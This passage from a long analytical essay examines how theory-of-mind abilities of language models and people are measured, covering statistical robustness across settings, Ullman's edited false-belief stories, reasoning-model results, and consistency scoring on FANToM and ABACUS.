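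This still doesn't show that GPT-5 is less robust than people. The regression excludes people because they took only the acting version. It also has no interaction term for model and setting, so it assumes that the wedding setting lowers every model's odds by the same factor. The wedding setting could have had no effect on GPT-5 and twice the pooled effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the regression wouldn't show the difference.

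The intervals may also be too narrow. Each of the 600 tasks contributes 12 results, one for each model and version, and the regression treats them as independent. If one wedding task has a confusing detail, several models may fail it, and the regression will count that single flaw as several pieces of evidence. Miller found that allowing for related results of this kind made the standard error about three times as large on one reading test and only 10% larger on another, so the size of the problem here is hard to guess.

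### Forty people are not one person

GPT-5 is a single model, while the human score in each setting is an average over many people. Averaging hides inconsistency when individuals are inconsistent in different ways. If half the participants did much better in hotels than in hospitals and the other half did the reverse, every individual would be inconsistent, but the group would score the same in both settings.

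Averaging across people can hide much of their individual inconsistency. If each person's true pass rates had a standard deviation of 10 points over the five settings, and each person's strong and weak settings were unrelated to everyone else's, the average of 40 people would have a standard deviation of only about 1.6 points (10/√40), compared with 10 points for a single model with the same inconsistency.

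A pattern found in a group need not hold for the individuals in it. Psychologists call this the ergodicity problem. *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data* argues that researchers too often measure groups to theorize about individuals. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes an analysis of six samples in which variance was up to four times as large within individuals as in groups. Those samples did not involve arranging beliefs, so the figure can't be used to correct the human result, but the direction of the error is the same.

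The study can't separate the two because each participant tried only 15 tasks, an average of three per setting. With three tasks in a setting, a single failure lowers a person's score there by 33 points. Measuring one person as thoroughly as GPT-5 would take all 600 tasks, or about 33 hours at the pace of the original sessions. Comparing GPT-5 with a group average is still fair for some purposes, such as deciding whether to give a job to GPT-5 or to a large pool of workers. However, the comparison doesn't support the suggestion that success reflects one general ability in people but not in models, because that is a claim about what goes on inside an individual.

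The different interfaces might also have made people look more consistent. People dragged pictures and could often ignore whether a container was a filing cabinet or a minibar, while the models had to use the names in their commands. If the names caused the models' extra sensitivity, some of it might disappear with a visual display, or appear in people with a text one. The researchers' text-only pilot might have helped test this, but they don't report its scores by setting.

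A subject's average also matters, because scores near 0% or 100% have little room to vary. Claude 3.5 Haiku passed no false-belief tasks, so its observed variance and chance variance are both zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that the standard formula wrongly suggests certainty in such cases. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 0% to about 4% for 0 passes in 88 tasks.

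The same effect applies more weakly to better subjects. An odds ratio of 0.729 lowers a score of 80% by 5.5 points, a score of 55% by 7.9 points and a score of 95% by only 1.7 points. So if GPT-5 were as sensitive as people, its scores on false-belief tasks should have varied slightly less than theirs. This is the only confound that favours GPT-5.

### Better measures of consistency

Variance also doesn't measure how well a subject does in its worst setting, and the pass rate there may be more useful to someone choosing a system. The study shows scores by setting only on charts, but the published averages and variances are enough to set limits, because none of five scores can be more than about 1.8 standard deviations from their average. GPT-5 must therefore have passed at least 72% of false-belief tasks in its worst setting, and people at most 59% in their best. Even if GPT-5 is less consistent,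 it did better than people in all five settings.

A player's lowest score across settings needs to be corrected for chance. A player with an 80% chance of success on every task will score about 75% on average in the worst of five settings with 88 tasks each, so a low minimum is evidence of a weakness in that setting only if it falls well below 75%.

Another useful measure would be the share of goals that a subject solves in every setting. Researchers use a similar all-or-nothing score for several questions about one scene. GPT-5's 90 failures could have fallen on as few as 18 goals, in which case it solved 80% of goals in every setting, or they could have included at least one on every goal, in which case it solved none in every setting. If GPT-5 had an independent 79.5% chance of success on each attempt, the expected share would be 32% (0.795 to the fifth power). A share well above that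 would show that GPT-5 tends to solve the same goals whatever the setting.

**Cochran's Q** tests whether one subject's pass rate depends on the setting when the same goals appear in all of them. It ignores goals that the subject always passes or always fails, and checks whether failures on the remaining goals pile up in particular settings. For five settings,

Q = 20 × S / D

S measures how much the number of passes varies between settings. It is the sum of the squared differences between each setting's number of passes and the average. D measures how mixed the results are for each goal. A goal passed in r of the five settings adds r × (5 − r) to D, so one passed in all five adds nothing and one passed in three adds 6. A Q above 9.5 is significant at the 5% level. Q avoids the problem with the upper limit because it uses the actual results for each goal. But it tests one subject at a time,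 and a significant result for GPT-5 beside a non-significant one for people would not show that the two differ.

A mixed model, a regression that gives each goal its own level of difficulty and can include a separate term for each participant, can make that comparison. With an interaction between subject and setting, it could estimate how much more a wedding reception affects GPT-5 than it affects people. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a mixed model to compare human and AI reviews of scientific papers, with a separate term for each paper so that an unusual one doesn't distort the result.

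Repeated runs would make all these measures more informative, because a model can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Slater and colleagues ran each task once. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero for every model except GPT-5, which doesn't allow this. Even a temperature of zero doesn't make agents fully repeatable. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and standard deviations exceeded 1.5 points even at zero. With the same randomness per task, the standard deviation on 88 tasks would be about 3.6 points, nearly as much as GPT-5's 4.1 across settings.

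Repeating each task shows whether a failure is due to the setting or to chance variation between runs. If GPT-5 achieved a goal in all five runs in the hotel and in none at the wedding, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. Bjarnason and colleagues also report the share of tasks that an agent solves on every attempt. One agent had an average success rate of 34.4% but solved only 15.5% of tasks in all five attempts.

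In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score an agent's consistency from 0 to 1 by running each task repeatedly. They take the share of runs that succeed, double it, subtract 1 and square the result. A task that an agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that it passes four times out of five scores 0.36. Across 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, they found that accuracy improved much more than reliability, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but with five runs it will average 0.2 by chance.

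The score for robustness to rewording is accuracy on reworded instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Because of the cap, chance can only lower a perfectly robust model's score. With 88 tasks in each condition and a true accuracy of 80% in both, such a model would average about 0.97.

Researchers can find the chance level of any measure by applying it where no effect can exist. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. For the belief tasks, researchers could run GPT-5 five times on the hotel tasks alone, treat the runs as five settings, and calculate the variance. A variance close to 0.0017 would mean that randomness between runs was enough to explain the original result.

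### How many tasks would be enough

Suppose GPT-5's true pass rates in the five settings average 80% with a standard deviation of 4 points, close to what the regression suggests for the models as a group. The table shows the probability that a test at the 5% level would detect this variation, assuming the tasks are independent.

| Tasks per setting | Standard deviation from luck alone | Typical observed standard deviation | Chance of detecting the effect |
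|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 4.3 points | 5.8 points | 28% |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 4.9 points | 60% |
| 300 | 2.3 points | 4.6 points | 80% |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 4.4 points | 96% |

With 88 tasks, the study would miss a real effect of this size nearly three times out of four. A conventional 80% chance of detecting it would require about 300 tasks per setting, or 1,500 in all. Matching results goal by goal in the analysis could reduce the number needed, depending on how much the goals differ in difficulty.

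Comparing GPT-5 with people in general requires more than five settings, not just more tasks in each. If the true standard deviations were 4 points for GPT-5 and 2 for people, the F ratio would settle near 4 as tasks were added, still below the five-setting threshold of 9.6. With 20 settings, the threshold falls to about 2.5.

Adding settings also makes the average score a better guide to places nobody has tested. Tasks in the same setting share whatever makes it easy or hard, so they provide less information than the same number of tasks from separate settings. The design effect, which Qiu used to predict the precision of test scores, measures this loss:

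design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of tasks per setting and ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between settings. If the pass rate averages 80% and its true standard deviation between settings is 4 points, ρ is 0.01. With 88 tasks per setting, the design effect is then 1.87, so GPT-5's 440 false-belief tasks estimate its pass rate in new settings about as precisely as 235 tasks would if each had a different setting.

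A larger study would be affordable. A program generates the tasks, and the list released with ExploreToM includes more settings. Detecting the same 4-point effect in people would take about 460 tasks per setting, because chance affects a pass rate more when it is near 50%. Five settings would require about 2,300 attempts by some 154 participants, who would earn a total of about £1,100 at the original rate.

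## Familiar false-belief stories with small changes

Slater and colleagues changed only the setting of each problem, but other researchers have tested small edits that should reverse the answer to a well-known story. Models have failed some of these edited stories too consistently for chance to explain. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original stories and 0% on two kinds of edited ones. The reasoning models of 2025 solve most of the edited stories, but not those two kinds. Researchers disagree about what such failures mean, and the question is still open for the 2025 models.

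### Kosinski's stories and Ullman's edits

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave several models forty false-belief tasks. A 2020 version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, roughly as many as children aged three and a half, and a January 2022 version solved 70%, about as many as six-year-olds.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small edits to two of these stories, including the one about the mislabeled popcorn bag. He gave the edited versions to GPT-3.5, the best of the models Kosinski had tested.

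| | Original story | Edited story |
|---|---|---|
| The bag | Full of popcorn, labelled "chocolate" | Full of popcorn, labelled "chocolate" |
| What Sam can see | Not the contents | The contents, because the plastic is transparent |
| What Sam does | Finds the bag and reads the label | Finds the bag and reads the label |
| What Sam should believe is inside | Chocolate | Popcorn |
| GPT-3.5's answer | Chocolate (99%) | Chocolate (95%) |

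The percentages are the probabilities that GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" as the next word in a sentence about Sam's belief. In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is at school. Ullman wrote four edited versions of each story, and GPT-3.5 failed all eight.

| Edit | What changes | Probability of the wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The bag is transparent | 95% |
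| 1B | Sam can't read | 98% |
| 1C | A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and she believes it | 97% |
| 1D | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| 2A | Both of the cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| 2B | The cat is on the containers instead of in them | 97% |
| 2C | Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat, and John believes him | 97% |
| 2D | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

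Some of GPT-3.5's answers depended on details even smaller than these. When Ullman asked which snack Sam was delighted to find in the story from edit 1A, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn, the right answer. An earlier version of the paper reported that it favoured chocolate, because Ullman had accidentally typed two spaces before one of the sentences and the extra space changed the model's answer.

Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average. Suppose a machine correctly answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, then fails at 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, but the failure suggests that it memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. The analogy works if the edited stories have answers as clear as those to multiplication problems, but later experiments cast doubt on that.

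### Stricter tests of GPT-4

Kosinski's first set of tasks contained only false beliefs, so a model could have passed by always assuming that the character is wrong. In a revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), Kosinski added three controls to every story. In the controls for the popcorn story, Sam looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag holds. Kosinski also repeated all four versions with the popcorn and chocolate swapped and asked two questions about each of the eight, so a model had to give 16 correct answers to solve one task. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, as mentioned earlier, but two models from November 2022 and March 2023 solved only 20%.

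These scores understate how often the models answer individual questions correctly, because solving a task requires 16 correct answers. If errors were independent, a model that answered 90% of the questions correctly would solve only 19% of the tasks (0.9^16), and GPT-4's score of 75% would correspond to answering about 98% of the questions correctly.

The controls are also easier than some of Ullman's edits, because they state what the character has looked at or heard. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) tested Ullman's edits on a larger scale by applying them to Kosinski's forty stories wherever they fitted. For the stories about a moved object, GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the originals and 83.3% when someone told the character about the move. On the other three edits, it did much worse and scored below a model from a year earlier.

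| Edit | GPT-3 (davinci-002, 2022) | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent containers | 66.7% | 0% |
| "In" becomes "on" | 71.4% | 0% |
| Question about the person who moved the object | 93.8% | 68.8% |

There were only 73 moved-object examples across all categories, so the exact percentages mean little. But the researchers generated the answers several times and got similar results. A model that guessed between the two containers would be right about half the time, so to score zero, GPT-4 must have been applying the usual answer systematically.

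Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shallow shortcuts, and suggest two causes. People rarely write down the obvious, so a story in which someone walks in and sees the cat is unusual in training data. Training chatbots to be helpful may also lead them to treat every detail as relevant, including a label that the character can't read.

### A failure and a success that both misled

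Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared models from 2023 with 1,907 people, 250 of whom took the five main tests while the rest took part in follow-up experiments. Both people and models made almost no errors on ordinary false-belief stories. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints and explaining why characters say things that aren't literally true.

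The exception was faux pas, in which someone gives offence without meaning to. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round and calls them horrible. People and models must say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 did clearly worse than people. Meta's LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on most of the other tests, did better than people and had a perfect score in all but one run.

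GPT-4 had almost never said that Lisa knew. It usually replied that the story didn't make this clear, which is literally true. The researchers therefore asked whether it was more likely that she knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 then answered every item correctly, which suggests that it had been able to work out the likely explanation but had not committed to it.

LLaMA2-70B's success was also suspect, because "no" was the right answer to every item. In a second follow-up, Strachan and colleagues wrote stories with three possible endings. In one story, Michael, who was awkward at school and wrote poetry, meets a former classmate at a reunion. Depending on the ending, she says she hopes the awkward poet from her English class isn't there, asks where the bar is, or asks whether Michael still writes poetry. The first remark suggests that she hasn't recognised him, the second gives no evidence either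 way, and the third suggests that she has.

People and GPT-4 changed their answers to match the ending. LLaMA2-70B didn't distinguish between the second and third endings, so its high score probably came from a tendency to answer that people don't know things. GPT-4 still hedged more than people did, giving unsure answers after the neutral ending in 42 of 90 responses, compared with 28 of 303 for people.

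Strachan and colleagues also gave Ullman's edits to 757 people. The GPT models again did badly, but people failed half of the edits too. Shapira and colleagues propose that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. Many adults would also lack it by that rule.

### New edits for reasoning models

All of these results are for models from 2023 or earlier. Testing newer models on the same stories is difficult because Ullman's paper is online and may be in their training data, a problem Ullman foresaw. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, January 2026) therefore uses a new story for each edit. In the new stories, Jake finds a shoe box labelled "nike shoes" that is full of toys, and a flower replaces the cat.

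They tested four reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3-mini. Only Claude's reasoning could be turned off completely, so they tested Claude with and without it. Each response earned 2 points if the answer and reasoning were both right, 1 if the reasoning came close or the model corrected itself when asked to explain, and 0 if the reasoning was wrong.

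The models first took the classic tests from *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, which include the Sally-Anne story and rewritten versions of it. In 2023, GPT-4 had scored well below children aged seven and eight on a second-order story with a completely new plot. This time, every model scored perfectly on the first-order stories, and only Grok-3-mini made a mistake on the second-order ones. Scores were almost as high on stories about lies, jokes and sarcasm, and on questions about nested beliefs. GPT-5 made one partial mistake across all the classic tests.

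The edited stories were harder. The table shows the score for each edit out of 4, with two questions per story.

| Edit | GPT-5 | R1 | Grok-3-mini | Claude | Claude without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: transparent box | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 1B: can't read the sign | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 1C: told by a friend | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1D: wrote the label himself | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
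| 2A: transparent containers | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2B: "on" instead of "in" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2C: told about the move | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| **Total out of 28** | **19** | **18** | **18** | **20** | **14** |

With reasoning on, the four models earned 73 of 80 points on the five easier edits and 2 of 32 on edits 2A and 2B. GPT-4 had scored zero on 2A and 2B in 2023.

The experiment has only seven stories and 14 questions, and the researchers report no scores for the eighth edit. Each edit appears in only one story, so a failure could be due to the edit or to something odd about that story. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on a question about which way Jake will turn his car when he can't read a road sign. The story gives no basis for choosing a direction, so a model could understand Jake's situation perfectly and still give an answer that a marker rejects. De Haan and colleagues also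 had no human sample, so nobody knows how people would have done on the new stories.

### Habit, imagination or an ambiguous story

The simplest explanation for the failures is that the models recognise a familiar kind of story and give the familiar answer. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model that attributes a false belief to a character even when the container is transparent has probably been explicitly trained on such tests. Claude's reasoning on edit 2B fits this explanation. Claude listed the events correctly, called the story a classic false-belief task, and concluded that Adu would look for the flower on the chest, where he had left it. It never considered that the flower was now in plain view on the suitcase.

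However, a model that only matched patterns should have failed the other edits too. Edit 2C has almost the same plot as 2B, including the closing remark that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. In 2C the flower is inside the containers, so Adu can learn of the move only from Lin's phone call, and every reasoning model took the call into account. The models therefore seem to give the familiar answer by default and abandon it when the story gives an explicit reason to. This default could have causes other than explicit training on the classic tests, since people also failed half of Ullman's edits.

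De Haan and colleagues instead argue that edits 2A and 2B are trivial only for someone who can picture the scene. A person imagines Adu walking in and seeing the flower, while a language model has to derive this from the words in several steps. They point to another partial failure with a visual element, in which a father walks into a flour-covered kitchen and remarks on how clean it is. Claude and Grok-3-mini answered that he hadn't noticed the mess, but he was being sarcastic.

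The individual results don't support this very well. Edit 1A also depends on seeing through a container, and three of the four reasoning models got full marks on it. Claude also understood the father's sarcasm when its reasoning was turned off, and turning off reasoning should not have improved its ability to picture a kitchen.

A clearer difference between 1A and the two hardest edits is how much the story spells out. The text of 1A includes the fact that you can see what is inside the box. In 2A, the flower ends up in an aquarium, and the reader has to remember that aquariums are transparent, assume that Adu looks at this one, and conclude that he now knows where the flower is. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) supports this explanation. The researchers added the inferences that people usually make for themselves to the stories, and the models' scores rose significantly.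 They conclude that failing such a test may not mean a model lacks theory of mind.

A weakness of this defence is that working out what someone can see, and therefore knows, is part of theory of mind. If the story states that inference, success shows only that a model can use the information once it has it. An assistant that needs to be told that people notice what is in front of them will sometimes misjudge what its users know, whatever the reason it needs to be told.

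GPT-5, at least, seems able in some cases to infer that people returning to a room notice whatever is in plain view. Characters do this in the game designed by Slater and colleagues, and GPT-5 could hardly have done so well without taking it into account. But the game has fixed rules, so it leaves less to guess than a story does.

The wording of the stories may also explain some of the wrong answers. In Ullman's version of 2B, John looks around the room, but de Haan and colleagues left this out. Their version says only that Adu comes in and doesn't know what happened, then asks where he will look for the flower. People don't usually look for something they can already see, so the question implies that he hasn't seen it. A reader who answers "on the chest" may have understood Adu's mind and inferred from the question that he hadn't seen the flower.

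Ambiguity can't explain every failure, because GPT-3.5 still failed when Ullman wrote that John looked carefully around the room. Researchers could easily test whether it explains the failures of reasoning models by giving both models and people many versions of 2A and 2B, including some in which Adu looks around and some in which he sees the flower. If the models answer correctly when told that Adu looks around, the original wording was the problem. If they answer correctly only when told that he sees the flower, they are failing to connect looking with knowing. If people also fail the original version, it wasn't a fair test.

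### Whether reasoning adds an ability or makes one more reliable

De Haan and colleagues argue that training models to reason makes them better at finding solutions they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new kind of social reasoning. They draw on an earlier study of reinforcement learning in other subjects, which found that reasoning models mostly solve problems that their base models, the versions before this training, can also solve with enough attempts.

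The comparison between the two versions of Claude fits this view. On the five easier edits, Claude scored 20 out of 20 with reasoning and 14 without. All six lost points came from half marks, so none of its answers on these edits was completely wrong. On 2A and 2B, Claude scored nothing without reasoning, and reasoning didn't help.

One answer that received half marks illustrates an unreliable ability. Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, Claude changed its answer and explained that Jake had packed the toys himself. It may have needed only a little reasoning to get the answer right. It may also have taken the question as a sign that its answer was wrong, in which case asking "why?" could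 equally have led it to abandon a correct answer.

The evidence that reasoning helps Claude with the easier edits is weak. Claude did better with reasoning on six of the ten questions and worse on none. If reasoning made no difference, a result this one-sided would occur about 3% of the time. But the questions come in pairs about the same story. Counted by story, Claude did better on four and worse on none, which would happen by chance about 12.5% of the time.

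The comparison also doesn't test the effect of reasoning training, as de Haan and colleagues acknowledge, because Claude has had that training even when its reasoning is turned off. A proper test would compare a reasoning model with its base model, and they suggest R1 and the model DeepSeek built it from. Each would need many attempts at every story, because a single zero could come from a model that never solves 2A or from one that solves it one time in twenty. If the base model sometimes succeeded, reasoning training could be said to have made an existing ability more reliable, but if it never did and the reasoning model often did, the training would seem to have added something.

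De Haan and colleagues also cite results on larger benchmarks, where reasoning models usually scored higher than other models. One of these benchmarks, ParaphrasedToMi, is a collection of reworded stories like Sally-Anne, some with false beliefs and some with true ones. The models tested on it date from 2024 and early 2025.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
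| GPT-4o, without reasoning | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

The reasoning models have higher average scores, but their separate scores for false and true beliefs are less impressive. As OpenAI's o3-mini reasoned for longer, it became almost perfect at false beliefs and much worse at true ones, and its average didn't change. It seems to have become more inclined to assume that characters are mistaken rather than more robust at reasoning about beliefs, much as LLaMA2-70B assumed that characters didn't know. OpenAI's larger o1 model improved on true beliefs with more reasoning effort, but at best it got only about half of them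 right.

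## Different questions about the same scene

Instead of editing a story, researchers can ask several questions about it and compare a subject's answers with each other as well as with the answer key. On two tests of this kind, FANToM and SimpleToM, models have repeatedly given answers that are inconsistent with each other. Models from 2026 do far better on FANToM than models from 2023, though they still trail a small human sample. On SimpleToM, GPT-5 almost always recognised what a character didn't know, but often predicted that the character would act as if they knew it.

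### Who heard what in a conversation

For *FANToM*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) had a language model write 256 small-talk conversations in which people come and go. In one, the others learn that Linda has a golden retriever while Kailey is away getting a coffee, and nobody mentions the breed after she returns. The model under test reads the whole conversation, so it has to separate what was said from what Kailey heard. The researchers ask about the same fact in several ways.

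| Kind of question | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | She doesn't know |
| Answerability, list | Who knows the correct answer to "What breed is Linda's dog?" | Linda, David, Sally |
| Answerability, yes or no | Does David know the correct answer? | Yes |
| Information access, list | Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? | Linda, David, Sally |
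| Information access, yes or no | Does Sally know this? | Yes |

Belief questions come in two forms, multiple choice and free response. Answerability questions take an extra step because the model has to find the breed before it can work out who knows it, whereas information-access questions state the breed.

Someone who misses part of a conversation may also form a false belief. In another example, Anna says while Gina is away that she got through hard workouts by remembering why she wanted to get fit. After Gina returns, Anna mentions that upbeat songs get her going. The right answer to "What does Gina think motivated Anna?" is therefore the music.

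All these questions depend on who heard what, so a subject that has worked this out should answer them all correctly. Kim and colleagues measured how often a model's answers to the answerability and access questions agreed about a character, whether or not those answers were right. GPT-4's answers agreed 67% of the time in June 2023, while those of Falcon 40B, a weaker open model, agreed 19% of the time.

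Contradictions like these show that a reader's answers don't come from a single account of the scene, which a low average doesn't show. If a reader wrongly assumes that Kailey overheard the others from the next room, they will say that she believes the dog is a golden retriever and include her in both lists. These wrong answers all follow from one mistake, and correcting it would fix them all. Another reader says that Kailey doesn't know the breed and then lists her among those who do. This reader has more right answers, but no single account produces them, so they are a poor guide to what the reader will say next. A contradiction also shows, without an answer key, that at least one answer is wrong.

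### Requiring every answer to be right

Kim and colleagues' strict score counts a set of questions as passed only if every answer is right. The version they use to compare models with people leaves out the free-response belief question, so it covers five question types.

A strict score, which requires every answer in a set to be correct, can be low even when mistakes are rare, as with Kosinski's tasks, which required 16 correct answers. If a subject answers each of five questions correctly 93% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all five right about 70% of the time (0.93⁵). It would pass 93% of the sets if its errors all fell on the same sets, and 65% if no two errors fell on the same set.

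Strict scoring also lowers results outside social reasoning. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0% on 615 business questions under standard scoring but 50.9% when only complete answers counted.

A low strict score therefore has to be compared with the score that the separate results would produce if errors were independent, because it is not evidence of inconsistency by itself. The table shows this comparison for the 2023 results. In the answerability and access columns, models had to get both the list and the yes-or-no answers right, while people answered only the list questions.

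| Subject | Belief (multiple choice) | Answerability | Access | Strict score if errors were independent | Highest possible strict score | Actual strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.8% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 77% | 91% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 73.3% | 28.6% | 29.0% | 6% | 29% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4, told to think step by step | 80.6% | 40.2% | 57.7% | 19% | 40% | 26.6% |
| Flan-T5 XL, trained on FANToM | 93.4% | 55.9% | 54.4% | 28% | 54% | 53.7% |

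People's eight wrong answers were in only 4 of the 32 sets, so someone who misunderstood a scene usually got more than one question about it wrong. GPT-4's errors were more scattered, though its strict score was low mainly because it did badly on the answerability and access questions.

Kim and colleagues trained Flan-T5 XL, a Google model, on other FANToM conversations. Surprisingly, its errors on the three kinds of question then fell on almost exactly the same sets. Its difficulty was in getting every question of a single kind right. It got 78.7% of the answerability lists right, but got both the list and the yes-or-no questions right in only 55.9% of sets. Kim and colleagues cite its strict score as a sign that it still lacked coherent reasoning, although its results were consistent across the three kinds.

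*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) provides scores for making the same comparison with models released between 2023 and early 2025. GPT-4o had a strict score of 11.1%, against 37.9% for DeepSeek R1 and 44.4% for OpenAI's o1-preview. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models did better because they are more consistent. But o1-preview also did about twice as well as GPT-4o on answerability (66.7% against 33.3%) and on access (63.5% against 32.7%). Multiplying each model's two scores gives 42% for o1-preview and 11% for GPT-4o, very close to their strict scores. The gap in strict scores is therefore little evidence that o1-preview was more consistent across different kinds of answer, although it may have been more consistent within each kind.

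### The 2026 rerun

A 2026 rerun of FANToM tested four newer models on 174 of the 870 question sets, with the same mix of conversation lengths and belief types as the full test. GPT-5.5 had a strict score of 67.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored above 60%. At this sample size, each score has a margin of error of about seven points.

The rerun exaggerates the improvement by comparing these results with GPT-4's 12.3% in 2023. GPT-4 scored 26.6% when the researchers told it to think step by step, which newer models often do by default. The original study also marked answers with a program that looked for fixed words such as "yes" and "knows", while the rerun used another language model, GPT-5.4-nano. Some of the gain could come from this change, because the original program may have rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. Regrading GPT-4's old answers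 would show how large this effect is, but it is unlikely to explain most of a 40-point gain.

The comparison with people is weaker because the human score of 87.5% comes from a small sample. In the 2023 study, 11 computer science students answered 32 sets between them and got 28 completely right, so the true score could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 95%. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between these students and GPT-5.5 only about 3% of the time, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

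People also had fewer chances to make mistakes, because they answered three questions per set while the models answered five types, with the yes-or-no questions repeated for every character. Kim and colleagues considered the yes-or-no questions redundant for anyone who had already made the lists. If people had answered five questions per set with the same average accuracy of about 92%, and their errors had been independent, they would have got all five right about 65% of the time. Their errors tended to cluster, so their score would probably have been higher.

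In the rerun, models failed in two main ways. In one conversation, Josue talks about volunteering in a village in Ecuador, and Nathaniel arrives afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel had heard the story. GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake in a conversation where Tatianna describes using her difficulties to help others. Cash is there and hears another person praise her for it, but GPT-5.5 required a more explicit sign that he had taken this in. This caution leads models to leave people out of lists.

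Reducing one of these errors can increase the other. The 2023 models mostly erred by listing people who didn't know the information. Telling them to think step by step reduced this error, but most of them then left out more people who did know it. OpenAI's o3-mini showed a similar trade-off between false and true beliefs.

Some of the apparent failures may be errors in the test. In one conversation, Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is present. Elena leaves, Nina comes in saying that she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition. A model answered that he believes she does know, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. This answer is at least as reasonable as the key's. If the model's other answers also assumed that Collin had confused the two women, they would be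 consistent with one another, even where they differed from the key.

Kim and colleagues had workers check the multiple-choice belief answers and removed the roughly 8.6% of question sets that the workers marked as wrong. The remaining errors affect scores more under strict scoring, because one wrong answer in the key can make a model fail a whole set. If 5% of sets contained such an error, a perfect reasoner could score no more than about 95%.

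### Pairing a fact someone heard with one they missed

A model that always says "she doesn't know" will be consistent and often right. *ABACUS* (Wang and Zang, 2026) rearranges FANToM into pairs of questions about the same person to detect this habit. One question is about a fact the person heard and the other is about a fact they missed, and a subject passes only by getting both right. Always giving the same answer scores 50% on single questions and 0% on pairs.

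| Model | Kind of question | Single questions | Pairs if errors were independent | Actual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Belief | 84.5% | 71% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | Answerability | 73.5% | 54% | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | Information access | 73.0% | 53% | 50% |
| Kev-4B | Belief | 61.0% | 37% | 26% |

Kimi K3 is a large reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its errors on the two questions in a pair seem to have been close to independent, so it shows no strong habit of assuming that people know things or that they don't. Kev-4B, a small model that chooses among fixed answers, did much worse on pairs than its score on single questions would suggest. It got exactly one question right in about 70% of pairs, which would happen if it usually gave the same answer whether or not the person had heard the fact.

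Wang and Zang then had Kimi K3 write programs that ask Kev-4B several simpler questions and combine the answers. In a story from another test, Tanya sees a low tide, an earthquake raises the water, and she notices the change. The program asks what Tanya first believed, what is true now, and whether she noticed. It then gives each possible answer a score:

score = (1 − w) × p₀ + w × p₁

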